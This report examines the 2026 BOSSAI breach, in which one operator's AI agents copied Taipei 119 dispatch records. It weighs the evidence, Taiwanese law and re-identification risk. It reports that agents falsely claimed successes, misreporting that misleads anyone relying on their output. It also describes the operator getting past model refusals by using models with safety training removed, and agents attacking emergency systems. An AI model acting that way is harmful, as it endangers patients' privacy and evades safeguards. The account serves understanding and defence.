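# The exposure of Taipei's emergency dispatch records in the BOSSAI breach of 2026

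## Taipei's 119 service, the BOSSAI system and how the breach came to light

On 4 November 2026 the security company Acronis reported in *BOSSAI* that one person in Taiwan had used 12 AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out several steps with software tools. The agents, known together as BOSSAI, had copied records from Taipei's dispatch system for 119, Taiwan's emergency number for ambulances and fire engines. Twelve days later the Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau announced a criminal case in which hackers had allegedly sold ambulance dispatch data to funeral businesses. The Newtalk reporter 張 (2026) wrote in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* that, according to the bureau, the suspects had built an attack system called BOSSAI.

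The two announcements share that name but concern different systems. Acronis described records from Taipei. The bureau's case is about systems belonging to the National Fire Agency, the Interior Ministry body that oversees Taiwan's city and county fire departments, and to the fire department of Taoyuan, a city west of Taipei.

### How a 119 call becomes a dispatch record

A dispatch record is the entry that a 119 centre keeps for one incident. Taiwan's state watchdog, the Control Yuan (監察院), investigated leaks of emergency data to funeral businesses. Its public report, *調查報告*, describes in detail how these records are created in the dispatch system that the National Fire Agency developed for local departments. The Control Yuan lacked the resources to examine every local system, and Taipei's may differ in its details, but the order of the steps probably varies little because it follows from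 the job itself.

When someone in Taipei dials 119, a call-taker in the city's command centre opens a case and records the caller, telephone number, address, map coordinates and a summary of what has happened for the crew. Reports that arrive by other channels go into the same system. The call-taker also gives the case a type, which separates a fire from a call for an ambulance, and a fall from a possible cardiac arrest. The system then sends the case to the station whose crew will go.

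Call-takers in Taipei have had a digital guide since 2025 with 13 standard procedures for emergencies such as acute chest pain and stroke, according to the broadcaster 三立新聞網 in *北市消防局首創數位救護系統！縮短急救空窗期、報案起即啟動生命之鏈* (2026). They use it to talk the caller through first aid until the ambulance crew arrives, and the hospital can prepare earlier for the patient. A 119 centre may therefore learn a good deal about someone's condition before a paramedic sees them.

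The centre tracks the case and updates its status until the crew has finished and the case is closed. Where a local department uses the agency's system, the agency says it receives the case data only after closure. The time of copying matters because an entry copied two minutes after the call describes an emergency in progress rather than a past one. The Taipei entries contained incident times, response types, case status and street-level locations. The Hacker News, in *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), described them as case records, not live tracking of ambulances.

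Ambulance crews also produce a second record about the patient, which fire departments may keep in a different system. New Taipei, the municipality that surrounds the capital, has had such a system since 2019. Its crews carry tablets that send vital signs, heart tracings and their assessments to partner hospitals while the patient is on the way. Taipei's fire department had a separate platform with patient data from 2018, which the agents also found.

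### Who runs the systems, and why they exchange data

The Taipei City Fire Department answers the capital's 119 calls and dispatches crews. The National Fire Agency supervises local departments and supplies some of them with software, but it does not take emergency calls. Departments that use its dispatch system run and maintain it themselves. These roles are not always so distinct. Kaohsiung's fire department, in the south of the island, built and runs two apps that carry the agency's name, one for dispatching crews and one for reporting emergencies.

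Private companies supply dispatch technology to fire departments, and the BOSSAI agents got into the database of one such supplier. Suppliers may also hold accounts inside a department's own systems. 監察院 noted that a 2024 audit in New Taipei found some suppliers' test accounts on the patient-record system still active. A department's security can therefore depend on how carefully a contractor handles passwords, even when its own staff and computers are in good order.

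The command centre, the crew's tablet, the hospital and the supervising agency all run their own software, and nobody has time to retype an address for each of them during an emergency. These systems usually share data through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. The requesting program sends a query in a fixed format, and the other program returns the data in fixed fields, such as time, type, status and place.

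The same regularity makes records easier to steal, because a program that has obtained one answer can repeat the query for other dates or districts and receive replies that are already sorted. How much anyone can take depends on how strictly the system checks requesters' identities and how much it releases to each one. The Hacker News reported that the agents obtained the Taipei records through the 119 system's API. In Taoyuan, too, the fire department responded to information about the case by changing the security of the connections between its systems.

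### BOSSAI and its operator

Lagonsin (2026), in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, reported that nine of BOSSAI's 12 agents were active in the period that Acronis examined, some maintaining the infrastructure and others scanning for weaknesses, writing reports or attacking. Although Acronis calls BOSSAI a mesh, none of the agents communicated directly with another. The operator, whom Acronis places in Hualien City on Taiwan's east coast, pasted the output of one agent into the next by hand.

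The operator also had trouble finding language models that would do the work. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but mostly refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese commercial open-weight models also refused and lectured the operator on cyber law. Acronis does not know whether a forged letter of authorisation would have changed the models' responses, so the refusals are weaker evidence of protection than they may seem.

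The operator used "abliterated" models for the attacks themselves. These models run on hardware under the user's control and have had their safety training removed. They followed instructions but performed less well. They had limited computing power and made frequent mistakes, and the operator had instructed them to work without asking questions. One agent came across a Honduran military base and dropped it as outside its assignment. Some agents mistook failed tests for successes. According to Lagonsin, more than half of the high or critical findings from one of the operator's security-testing tools were false.

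These weaknesses help to explain why there were fewer victims than targets. The agents collected data from, or gained access to, about ten organisations, all in Taiwan, Mexico or Thailand. *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records* (Reyes, 2026), a summary of press coverage, reports about 15 more organisations that the agents attacked without a confirmed break-in. In at least eight other countries, the agents had only scanned or queued targets, so the figure of 11 countries reflects the operator's reach but is a poor measure of the damage.

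Taiwan was by far the most heavily targeted country. Acronis saw no clear affiliation or goal beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible, and could only presume that the operator wanted to make money from the break-ins.

### The operator's server as evidence

Almost everything publicly known about the Taipei records comes from the server from which the operator ran the agents. Acronis's researchers at first took it for a badly configured development machine left open to the internet. It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, login details and data from victims. According to Reyes, the researchers watched the operation for 12 days.

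Investigators of a breach usually work from whatever traces the attacker failed to erase on the victim's systems. In this case, the researchers had files from the attacker's server showing the operator's instructions, the steps the agents took in response and the data that came back. Finding victims' data on an attacker's machine is strong evidence that it was copied. The operator also had no obvious reason to fake tens of thousands of working files, including long records of failure, on a server that nobody was supposed to find.

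The files still need careful reading, especially where an agent describes its own success. For example, a scanning tool reported a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre. An agent's claim to have broken in is weak evidence until a researcher finds matching data or another trace of access.

The operator also used other rented machines, and activity confined to those machines or to a phone may have left no trace on this server. The server's files cannot show who received a record after it left the server, or whether a buyer ever used it. They also cannot rule out that a stranger found the open server before Acronis did and stole the victims' data a second time. Finding out how much data the Taipei system gave out in total, and to whom, would require the fire department's own access logs.

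Acronis and the bureau differ on how many people were behind BOSSAI. Acronis is highly confident that it was one person. According to 張, the bureau attributes BOSSAI to three suspects, who allegedly ran it through rented servers abroad, and its officers searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan. The operator is likely connected to the suspects, given the shared name and the Hualien address. One of the three may have worked on the server alone while the others had different tasks, or several people may have used one account, which could look like a single person in the files. Acronis published before the searches, so it could not compare its operator with the suspects, and the bureau's account in 張 does not identify any of the three as the one who ran the agents.

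### Two investigations and their dates

Taiwan's police were already investigating when Acronis published. Their case began in September, when a funeral operator clashed with a bereaved family at the scene of a death, as 詹 (2026) reported for the public broadcaster PTS in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*. Police from the Zhongli precinct in Taoyuan caught the man on 2 September. To find out how he had learned of accidents so quickly, they spent more than two months tracing the source with prosecutors and the Investigation Bureau. According to the news service 報新聞, in *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), they checked the fire services' systems for abnormal connections and compared these with other digital traces, which led them to the suspects.

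Acronis investigated the breach starting from the server. The Hacker News noted that the company's report does not say whether anyone told the Taiwanese authorities or the affected organisations, and neither 張 nor 報新聞 mentions Acronis in connection with the arrests. The report may have prompted the searches, which followed within days, but the police had a two-month head start and the timing may be a coincidence.

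Trade journalists, including Cerrudo (2026) in *One Hacker Used 12 AI Agents to Target Taiwan's Emergency Services*, covered the Acronis report on the day it appeared. Wider coverage followed on 9 November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | Alleged start of the attacks on national and local fire-service systems | Investigation Bureau, in 張 |
| 2 September | Zhongli police catch the funeral operator | 報新聞 |
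| 4 November | Acronis publishes its findings on BOSSAI; first trade press coverage | Acronis, Cerrudo |
| 9 November | Wider press coverage of the Taipei dispatch records | The Hacker News, Reyes |
| 10 to 13 November | Searches and arrests in the Taoyuan case | 報新聞, 張 |
| 16 November | The Investigation Bureau announces the case and names BOSSAI | 張 |

The bureau gives April as the date when the suspects began to attack the systems in its own case, not as the date when the agents copied Taipei's records. The sources disagree about the dates of the searches. 報新聞, whose account follows the Zhongli police, gives 10 and 12 November, while 張, following the bureau, gives 12 and 13 November and mentions eight search teams. Each body may have counted only the operations in which its own officers took part.

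In August, Focus Taiwan had reported a separate July incident in which attackers used AI agents against Taiwanese government agencies (*AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026). The Ministry of Digital Affairs attributed that attack to hackers overseas.

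## What was copied, what was left open and what was only attempted

Press accounts of BOSSAI used "exposed", "accessed" and "stolen" loosely, sometimes for the same system. The agents went after seven targets connected with Taiwan's emergency services, but there is good evidence of copying from only one, Taipei's dispatch system.

This section sorts the findings into five grades. Data counts as exfiltrated if the agents copied it out of the victim's system. A system counts as accessed if the agents got inside and could read its contents, but nobody has shown that they copied any out. It counts as exposed if anyone who found it could have read its contents, whether or not anyone did. A target counts as attempted if the agents scanned or attacked it without a confirmed entry. A finding counts as falsely reported if an agent or one of its tools reported a flaw or break-in that did not exist.

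"Exposed" describes the owner's system and "accessed" describes what the attacker did, so both can apply to one system. The grades reflect the evidence available in November 2026, and evidence from a fire department's own access logs could still change a target's grade.

### The dispatch records

The dispatch records are the clear case of exfiltration. The agents requested them from the 119 system's API. The records covered seven of Taipei's 12 districts and gave each incident's time, response type, case status and street-level location. Lagonsin wrote that the agents extracted the records. Spring News' *BOSSAI แฮกเกอร์คุม AI 12 ตัวโจมตีทั่วโลก* (2026), a Thai article that credits Thailand's national cyber security agency, said only that the attacker could access 119 data. Lagonsin's wording is probably right, because Acronis had the operator's files, while the Thai article was mostly about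 Thai universities and gave Taiwan a single paragraph.

A full entry in the national software also has the caller's telephone number, the map coordinates and a summary for the crew. Neither Lagonsin nor Reyes mentions any of these among the copied data, so the API may have left them out of its replies. "Street-level" could mean a street name alone or an address with a house number. Even a street name may let a neighbour work out who the ambulance came for.

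Lagonsin and Reyes do not say how many records were copied or what period they cover, and they do not name the seven districts. If calls came evenly from all 12 of the city's districts, ten cases picked at random would cover about seven districts on average, and a hundred would almost certainly cover nearly all of them. Seven districts therefore suggests that the agents either copied very few records or copied selectively, perhaps because they queried one district at a time and stopped partway. Acronis may also have counted the districts in a sample of the files. The figure fits a dozen records from one afternoon about as well as several years of cases from seven chosen districts, so it does not show that more than half of the city's emergency calls were copied.

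It is also unclear whether the API required a login. Reyes attributed the campaign's successes to default passwords, exposed entry points and SQL injection, a technique for sending commands to a website's database through an input field. The default password belonged to a supplier, and the SQL injection worked against a lending firm and the Thai universities, so the dispatch API may have been one of the exposed entry points. This inference is weak, because Reyes was working from The Hacker News's article and may have meant only the patient platform.

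### How fresh the records were

The Hacker News described the data as case records, not live ambulance tracking. That description rules out a feed of vehicle positions, but it does not establish how long after each call the agents copied the record. The gap could have been minutes or years.

An earlier incident in Kaohsiung shows that case records can be obtained in real time. According to Focus Taiwan, investigators said that a former private ambulance driver had intercepted the time of each call, the case type, the address and the coordinates, which are much the same fields as in Taipei but with a more precise location. The suspect allegedly took a large amount of reference information from a contractor's machine in 2022. By the investigators' account, he later used the same technique to collect cases from 21 counties and cities as they happened. This was not vehicle tracking either, but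 the recipients could see where emergencies were in progress.

The Taipei records include a case status field, which is some evidence that the API released open cases as well as closed ones. If it had released only closed cases, nearly every record would have had the same status, and its designers would have had little reason to include the field. But the field may simply separate completed calls from cancelled ones. Even open cases would be out of date by the time a buyer got them if the attacker queried the API once and left the results on a server for a month.

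The operator had to pass results from one agent to the next by hand, which suggests that the copying was occasional. However, a simple script can repeat a query every minute without any agent or manual help. Acronis could probably settle the matter by comparing the incident time in each record with the time the file appeared on the operator's server. A gap of a few minutes across many records would mean that someone was following Taipei's emergencies as they happened. Neither Lagonsin nor Reyes reports such a comparison.

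### The patient platform

The patient platform held more sensitive material, but the evidence that anyone copied it is weaker. This separate fire department system let visitors see ambulance patients' data without logging in. The data included ECG readings, video from ambulances and, according to Lagonsin, vital signs. Reyes takes "patient data from 2018" to mean data from that year alone, although the phrase could also mean data from 2018 onwards. Eight-year-old records would not help someone reach the scene of an emergency, but they are still private, and video of a patient in an ambulance could still harm that patient if released.

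Acronis gave two versions of what happened to this data. Its report's summary describes "confirmed data exfiltration of medical data" and personal information at universities and emergency services, but the detailed account of the platform, as The Hacker News pointed out, says only that the records were exposed. Lagonsin's article has the same inconsistency. It lists emergency patient care records among the confirmed thefts, but a few paragraphs later says only that the platform exposed them. Spring News wrote only that the attacker could access the patient data.

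There is a reasonable case for the summary. The universities lost details of administrators and students, so any medical data must have come from the emergency services, and the patient platform is its most obvious source. Acronis also knew that the platform contained heart readings and video. If it learned this from the agents' files, the agents had probably opened at least a few records, and opening a record over the internet means receiving a copy of it. On this reading, "exposed" describes how the agents got in and was not meant to suggest that they took nothing.

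The detailed account is still the better guide, because Acronis was careful elsewhere to distinguish between a flaw and a confirmed theft. It confirmed copying at three Thai universities, including a 2,563-row administrator table at one. At two more it confirmed the flaw but no theft. Researchers who were that careful about student data would probably have said so plainly if they had found patients' heart readings on the operator's server. A bulk copy of the video would also have been hard to overlook, because video files are large. The summary may include the dispatch records under medical data, since a type of response can reveal that somebody was ill, or it may simply compress too much into one sentence.

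The agents most likely found the platform, saw enough to know what it held and did not copy it in bulk to the server that Acronis examined. They could have sent data to one of the operator's other machines. The platform therefore belongs among the exposed systems. Some access is likely, but large-scale copying is unproven.

Anyone else who found the platform could have read the same records, perhaps long before BOSSAI existed, and may be a greater worry for the patients than the operator. The operator's files would contain no trace of that access. According to The Hacker News, Acronis's report does not say whether the exposed data is still accessible.

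### The other five targets

The Hacker News lists five further targets tied to the emergency services. The grades in the last column follow the definitions above.

| Target | What the agents did | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of fire-dispatch technology | Logged in to the database's administration page with a default password, then failed to install a program for controlling the server | Access to 18 or more database tables | Accessed |
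| Emergency management information system | Found an encryption key in the code that the website sends to visitors' browsers | Contents of login cookies readable, including an administrator's identity; no confirmed break-in | Attempted, with a key exposed |
| National disaster-response centre | Ran a scanning tool that reported a critical flaw in the web server | The flaw did not exist | Falsely reported |
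| National Fire Agency login portal | Tried to guess logins | No confirmed access | Attempted |
| Fire departments in five cities | Scanned systems to identify their software | No confirmed break-in | Attempted |

The supplier is the most serious case of the five, because the agents actually got into its database. It is hard to judge how much they could read there, since the 18 tables might hold every customer's details or little more than settings and test data. The Hacker News reports that the agents had access to the tables but does not say they copied them. Even a small leak could be dangerous, because the supplier has links to working dispatch systems.

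The emergency management system is a borderline case because the agents found a real weakness and learned an administrator's identity from it, but no entry into the system itself has been confirmed. Websites use login cookies to recognise users who have already signed in, and encrypt them so that outsiders cannot read them. The key to this system's cookies was in code that every visitor's browser downloads, which defeated the purpose of encrypting them.

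Acronis found no confirmed access to the National Fire Agency's portal, but the Investigation Bureau, according to 張, says the suspects used BOSSAI to obtain dispatch information from the fire services' systems, including the agency's. Both can be true. The portal is a single sign-on page, where staff log in once to reach several applications, and guessing passwords there is only one way into the agency's systems. The bureau describes attacks on the dispatch system, which the suspects may have reached by another route. They may also have worked from another server, or in the months before Acronis began to watch. No court has tested the bureau's allegation, but Acronis's finding of "no confirmed access" is weak evidence against it.

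The same caution applies to the five cities. Attackers scan many systems to find out what software they run, but they enter far fewer of them. Neither The Hacker News's list nor Reyes's names the cities, so it is unclear whether Taoyuan, whose fire department is part of the criminal case, was among them.

### False findings and missed ones

The scanning tool reported a flaw at the disaster-response centre that, if real, would have let outsiders run their own commands on the web server and been among the worst findings of the campaign. Tools of this kind often look up the version number that a server reports in a list of known flaws, without testing whether the flaw is there. If an administrator has repaired the software without changing its version number, the tool raises a false alarm. It is unknown whether this happened at the centre.

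Language models added errors of their own. Acronis found that weaker models were especially prone to inventing things when handling large amounts of data, and the agents produced more output than one person could check. The operator's habit of pasting one agent's report into another probably made this worse, because the second agent had no independent grounds for rejecting what it received. A false finding could pass through several reports and look better supported each time.

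Lagonsin notes that the altered models also sometimes missed targets, so a log that records no success does not prove that a system was secure. False alarms are easier to correct because a researcher can check whether the reported flaw exists. When an agent misses a flaw, there is nothing to check, and the defenders may learn of it only when somebody else uses it. For the fire departments in the lower grades, the files are therefore better evidence that the operator was interested in them than that their systems were secure.

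### Whether copying from an open interface is theft

"Steal" is the usual word in headlines about the Taipei records. That word is harder to defend if the API required no password, because the agents would then have sent a request and received a response, as any visitor could have done.

Theft is probably the wrong legal term here. Taiwan's Criminal Code defines theft as taking another person's movable property, and copying a record leaves the original where it was. Since 2003 the code has dealt with computer data in a separate chapter on computer misuse. One offence in that chapter is entering someone else's computer by using their password, breaking its protection or exploiting a flaw. Another, which applies however the offender got in, is obtaining data from someone else's computer without good reason and so harming the public or another person.

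If the dispatch API required a login and the agents bypassed it, both offences could apply. If it didn't require one, prosecutors would have to argue that the missing login was itself a flaw and that the operator exploited it. A defence lawyer could reply that an interface that responds to every request looks public. The offence of obtaining data would be easier to prove, and the argument would then be about harm and whether the operator had any good reason to take the records, though it is hard to think of one.

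三立新聞網's *國家資安院內鬼「爬蟲」吸公文28萬次 前副主任等4人起訴* reports that four people were indicted for allegedly exploiting an API flaw at Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security. They allegedly wrote a program that ran more than 200,000 times and collected official documents, personnel data and budget data. Prosecutors charged them with computer misuse and breaches of the data-protection law. 三立新聞網 also reported that prosecutors in the Taoyuan case asked the court to detain suspects for computer-misuse offences.

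Misusing personal data can be an offence even when no password is bypassed. In *消防員偷查個資將被停職 中校軍醫主任最慘得入獄「一定上訴」*, 許 (2026) reported for the news site ETtoday on a Taichung firefighter who was in a lawsuit over a road accident. The firefighter asked the head of a military hospital's emergency department to look up the other party's medical record, then gave the reply to the court as evidence. A court convicted both under the data-protection law, and the doctor said an appeal would follow. The doctor was presumably entitled to log in to the hospital's records, so the offence lay in what the two did with that access. The same reasoning would count against someone who collected patients' data from a platform with no login.

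The best argument for the operator is that Taipei publishes incident data through an API. *Information on residential theft locations in Taipei City* (2020), a free dataset under an open licence, gives the type, date, time period and location of burglaries from January 2015 to November 2023. The dispatch records have similar fields, so a visitor could not have been certain from the open interface or the kind of data that the 119 records were off limits.

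The burglary list differs from the dispatch records because of how the city prepared it. It gives a time period for each burglary, while the dispatch records give the exact time of each incident. The city removed identifying details to comply with the data-protection law and updates the list only once a year. It also attached a licence setting out how people may use the data. An attacker who finds an undocumented interface to an emergency system sees no such signs of permission. If Taipei had published its 119 cases in the same form, some of what the agents copied would already have been public, and the breach would have exposed only what the published version left out, such as exact times and cases still in progress.

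## What a dispatch record without a name reveals about a person

The Hacker News does not list a name among the fields in the Taipei dispatch records. The conclusion that copying the records therefore harmed nobody depends on three premises: the copied fields contain no names, nobody can connect a nameless record with a particular person, and a record that nobody can connect with a person is harmless.

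As far as the published evidence shows, the premise about the fields is correct. The premise about connecting records with people is much weaker because it treats two tasks as one. Re-identifying a record requires both singling out the right record and learning who the patient was. Singling out a record is usually easy in Taipei, but learning the patient's name can be trivial or impossible, depending on the address. The premise about harm is also partly wrong, because someone wrongly identified as the patient can be harmed too.

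### Singling out one record

Suppose a man sees an ambulance in his lane one afternoon and later obtains the copied records. He can find the right entry if few others fit what he remembers. A rough estimate of the number that fit is:

m = r × w × s

Here r is the number of ambulance runs per hour in the city, w is the time window in hours, and s is the street's share of the city's runs. The result, m, is the expected number of matching cases. Since the man already knows that one case happened, he can read m as roughly the number of other cases that would match by coincidence.

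Taipei City Government counted 139,733 ambulance runs in 2024, so r is about 15.9 runs an hour. The city's statistics department, 臺北市政府主計處 (2025), reports in *市政統計週報* that there were 91,639 runs in the first eight months of 2025, or 15.7 an hour, nearly the same rate. The 2024 table divides runs by district, not street, so s has to be estimated from population. Taipei had 2,490,869 registered residents at the end of 2024, according to the department's *臺北市重要統計速報* (2026).

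In an invented record, an ambulance went to a lane with 1,000 residents at 14:32 on a Tuesday in March 2024, and the case is closed. If the lane gets its proportional share of runs, s is about 0.0004. The man remembers only that the ambulance came between two and three o'clock, so w is 1. Then m is 15.9 × 1 × 0.0004, or about 0.006, which means he would find a second matching case about once in 160 attempts.

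The table repeats the calculation for longer windows and for an invented avenue with 25,000 residents. Each percentage is the chance that no second case matches, which is e^(−m) if emergencies occur independently.

| What the searcher knows about the time | Lane with 1,000 residents | Avenue with 25,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| The hour | m = 0.006 (99%) | m = 0.16 (85%) |
| The day | m = 0.15 (86%) | m = 3.8 (2%) |
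| The week | m = 1.1 (34%) | m = 27 (under 1%) |
| The month | m = 4.6 (1%) | m = 115 (under 1%) |

These figures assume that ambulance runs are spread evenly across residents and hours of the day. In fact, Wanhua, an old district in the west of the city, had about 87 runs per 1,000 residents in 2024, while Neihu, in the east, had about 40. A lane with a care home or a metro entrance will have far more than its share, and afternoons are presumably busier than nights. But even if the invented lane had ten times its proportional share, m for a one-hour window would be only 0.06, so the estimate can be badly off without changing the answer for a small street and a known hour.

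The response type could narrow the search further. Crews took about 91,560 people to hospital in the first ten months of 2024, according to the 臺北市政府主計處 bulletin for that November. Seizures made up 1,475 cases (1.6%), behavioural or psychiatric emergencies 2,244 (2.5%) and falls from a height 270 (0.3%). A searcher who knows only that somebody in the lane had a seizure in March can multiply 4.6 by 0.016 and get 0.07. That is about half the figure for someone who knows the day but not the cause, so the month and the seizure together narrow the search more. The response types would help very little if they only separate ambulances from fire engines, and nobody has published an example of the copied ones.

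### From a record to a name

The man in the lane started with an event he had seen. A stranger who starts from the record has a harder job, because he has only a time and a street where 1,000 people live.

A house number would narrow the search a great deal. The average Taipei household had 2.32 members at the end of 2024, so a walk-up building with eight flats has about 19 residents. If the stranger also learns that the patient was over 65, as 23% of the city's residents are, about four candidates remain. A house with one household leaves two or three people, and a day of watching the front door might be enough to identify the patient. A tower with 200 flats has more than 460 residents, and nothing in the record distinguishes the patient from the others.

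Identifying the person in a record can be much faster with information from other people than by calculation. A neighbour may have watched the crew carry someone out. A man may know that his sister went to hospital that night but not why. A news report may give a crash victim's surname and age, or a bystander may post a timestamped photograph of an ambulance.

*Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts how paparazzi photographs made it possible to track celebrities in New York's published taxi data. The data named no passengers, but the photographs often showed a cab's identifying number. This case is a closer parallel to the dispatch records than most privacy research, because a taxi trip, like an ambulance run, is a single event at a known time and place.

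A location does not identify the patient when it is a public square, a station or a hotel. The patient could be anyone who was there, and a list of residents would not help. Such cases are common. Traffic accidents accounted for 17,006 of the people taken to hospital in the first ten months of 2024, almost a fifth, and their records would mostly give a stretch of road where the patient does not live. Without a witness or a news report, many of these records will probably never be linked to a name.

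### What research on phones and GPS adds

Research on re-identification has dealt mostly with repeated traces, in which the same person appears at many times and places. The best-known study is *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues. They used 15 months of mobile-phone records from 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour of a call or message and the antenna that handled it. They drew random points from one person's trace and counted how many traces contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of the traces.

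The researchers measured only singling out, the first of the two tasks. A unique trace has no name on it, and they did not name anyone. People often overstate this result. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, for example, describes it as a way to "de-identify users with an accuracy of 95%".

Home and work addresses are the obvious way to complete the second. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* also cites an earlier study by Zang and colleagues, in which up to 35% of a network's users could be identified from their two most visited antennas if the addresses were available. Smaller areas identify far more people. According to a survey of the field, *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), knowing the census districts where people live and work singles out 5% of them and leaves another 40% hidden among only nine others. Knowing the census blocks, which are much smaller,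 singles out nearly everyone. In Taipei, a house number similarly narrows down a location much more than a street name does.

In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, de Montjoye's group estimated that the risk falls slowly as a dataset grows, and that four points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The group was testing an objection to the 2013 study, that people might be safer in a larger dataset. Its estimates came from a statistical model based on how many records people leave, at what hours, and how often they return to the same places.

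*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2025) also tested whether hiding places and dates helps, using location traces of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days. The publisher had replaced coordinates with cells in an unnamed grid and dates with day numbers. The researchers flipped and rotated the grid in eight ways and compared each version with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. Nagoya matched best by a wide margin. To find the dates, they looked for weekdays when people behaved as they do at weekends. One was a Tuesday, and the pattern fitted only the autumn of 2019, when Japan had a one-off holiday for the emperor's enthronement. Activity also dropped sharply on the day of Typhoon Hagibis. With the map and calendar restored, one known point was enough to single out about 13% of users, and two points about 97%.

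The Taipei records already give real streets and exact times, so nobody needs to do such detective work on them. But the percentages do not apply to these records, for one reason that would make them higher and another that would make them lower.

A phone location trace has a code that links all of one person's points, so anyone who recognises the person from four of them can read the rest and learn where that person sleeps, works and worships. None of the reported dispatch fields links two emergencies involving the same patient. Finding one record therefore reveals only that emergency.

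Ambulance calls are also much rarer than phone signals. A single point in a phone dataset often matches many people because so many phones are active in the same half-hour. Precise GPS points are less likely to coincide. In one dataset in *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015), a single place and time was unique in 89.5% of cases. With about 16 ambulance runs an hour across a city of 2.5 million people, one hour and one small street are usually enough to single out a dispatch record, whereas singling out a phone takes several points.

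The lack of a code protects people less if they have repeated emergencies, because records without names can then reveal where they live as well as an illness. A woman with epilepsy might move to another part of Taipei to get away from a violent former husband. If relatives told him the dates of two of her seizures, he could compare the records for those days. Crews took about five people a day to hospital with seizures in 2024, so each date would give him roughly five locations, and the only street on both lists would probably be hers. For this to work, the records would have to cover both days and her district and give seizures as a response type, and the copied set may meet none of these conditions.

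### What somebody could learn, and whom it could hurt

A good reply to much of this is that someone who can identify the patient usually knows about the emergency already, and so learns nothing new from the record. This could be a neighbour who saw the stretcher or a relative who knew the patient had gone to hospital.

How much a record without a name reveals to a neighbour who saw the ambulance depends mostly on the response type. Seeing the ambulance doesn't show him whether it came for a broken hip or a suicide attempt. If the response type gives the reason, he learns something the patient may have hidden from colleagues, a landlord or a spouse. If it is only "ambulance", he can confirm the time but learns little else.

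Someone with the whole file can also look up any date in any district it covers, without having been there to witness the call. An employer who doubts an employee's reason for missing a shift could check whether an ambulance was sent to her street that day, and one side in a custody dispute could do the same with the other's street. There is no evidence that anyone has used the Taipei records in this way.

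A record can harm people even when readers identify the wrong person. Ambulances took nobody to hospital on 31,690 of the 139,733 runs in 2024, so a record is poor evidence that anyone was seriously ill. A reader may still decide that a psychiatric call at number 12 was about the quiet man on the third floor, and the rumour will hurt him whether or not it is true. The building's owners can also lose money, because homes where somebody has died by suicide or violence sell at a discount in Taiwan, and websites collect their addresses. A record of a fall from a height that includes a house number could lead buyers to suspect a death at that address, even if the person survived.

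Approaches to bereaved families are a separate harm, and they depend on fresh records. Most of the harms described here do not.

### Why the patient platform is different

Re-identification matters less for the patient platform, because its contents are sensitive even without a name. An ECG is a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A doctor can see an irregular rhythm, signs of an old heart attack or a pacemaker in it, without inferring anything from a street or a response type. The signal also differs enough between people that engineers have built systems to recognise them by it. These systems need another recording of the same person for comparison, so the risk is remote for most patients.

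Video from an ambulance is worse. It may record a patient's face and voice while he is half-dressed, confused or unconscious. Anyone who knows him can recognise him without a database, so formulas like the one above are of little use for such a recording. He had no real opportunity to object to the camera, and relatives and crew may be in the picture too.

The age of the data gives people only limited protection. A face is still recognisable after eight years, and many heart conditions last for life. Someone who took an overdose at 19 may now be a 27-year-old teacher with much more to lose from the video. Patients also cannot replace an ECG or a medical history as they can a leaked password. Street-level records do lose some accuracy as people move. In 2025 alone, 158,677 people moved out of a Taipei district and another 70,118 changed address within one, together more than 9% of the city's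 residents. A record from 2018 may now point to a household that had nothing to do with it, and the new tenants could attract the suspicion.

### Where the records fall under Taiwan's data-protection law

A record can count as personal data under Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act without containing a name. Article 2 lists kinds of personal data, such as names, identity-card numbers, medical records and contact details, and ends with any other information that can identify a person directly or indirectly. The act's enforcement rules treat data as indirectly identifying if the body that holds them cannot identify the person from those data alone but can by comparing, combining or linking them with other data.

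For the Taipei fire department, the dispatch records almost certainly meet this test, because it can connect the four copied fields with a person by opening the full entry, which includes the caller's number. As far as anyone has reported, the operator had no such entry, and a defence lawyer could argue that the fields stopped being personal data once they reached his server. Prosecutors could answer that news reports, maps and what neighbours know are also "other data", and that anyone can get them.

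Taiwan's Constitutional Court has leaned towards the broader reading. In its 2022 ruling on the national health-insurance database, it treated data as personal unless it is objectively no longer possible to restore them and identify someone indirectly. By that standard, a record from a lane with a few houses is probably personal data, whoever holds it. A record of a traffic accident at a large junction is harder to classify, and a court might have to sort the records by location instead of ruling on the whole file at once.

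The act doesn't cover the dead, because its enforcement rules limit "individual" to living people. This matters for cardiac arrest records. In the first eight months of 2025, crews in Taipei dealt with 1,253 patients in cardiac arrest, and 473 regained a pulse before reaching hospital or within two hours of arriving. Most of the others presumably died. The act may still protect their relatives' data, for example if the caller was a daughter who lives at the address.

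Article 6 gives stricter protection to six kinds of data: medical records, medical treatment, genetics, sex life, health examinations and criminal records. Under the enforcement rules, medical data comes from examination or treatment by doctors or other medical personnel. An ordinary dispatch record fits this definition poorly, because the call-taker chooses the response type from what the caller says, before anyone has examined the patient. A lawyer for the patients could reply that "possible cardiac arrest" describes a person's health no matter who typed it, and that the call-taker was already guiding first aid. This argument would be easier to make under European law, which defines health data to include information that reveals a person's state of health. Under Taiwan's narrower wording, the dispatch records are more likely ordinary personal data.

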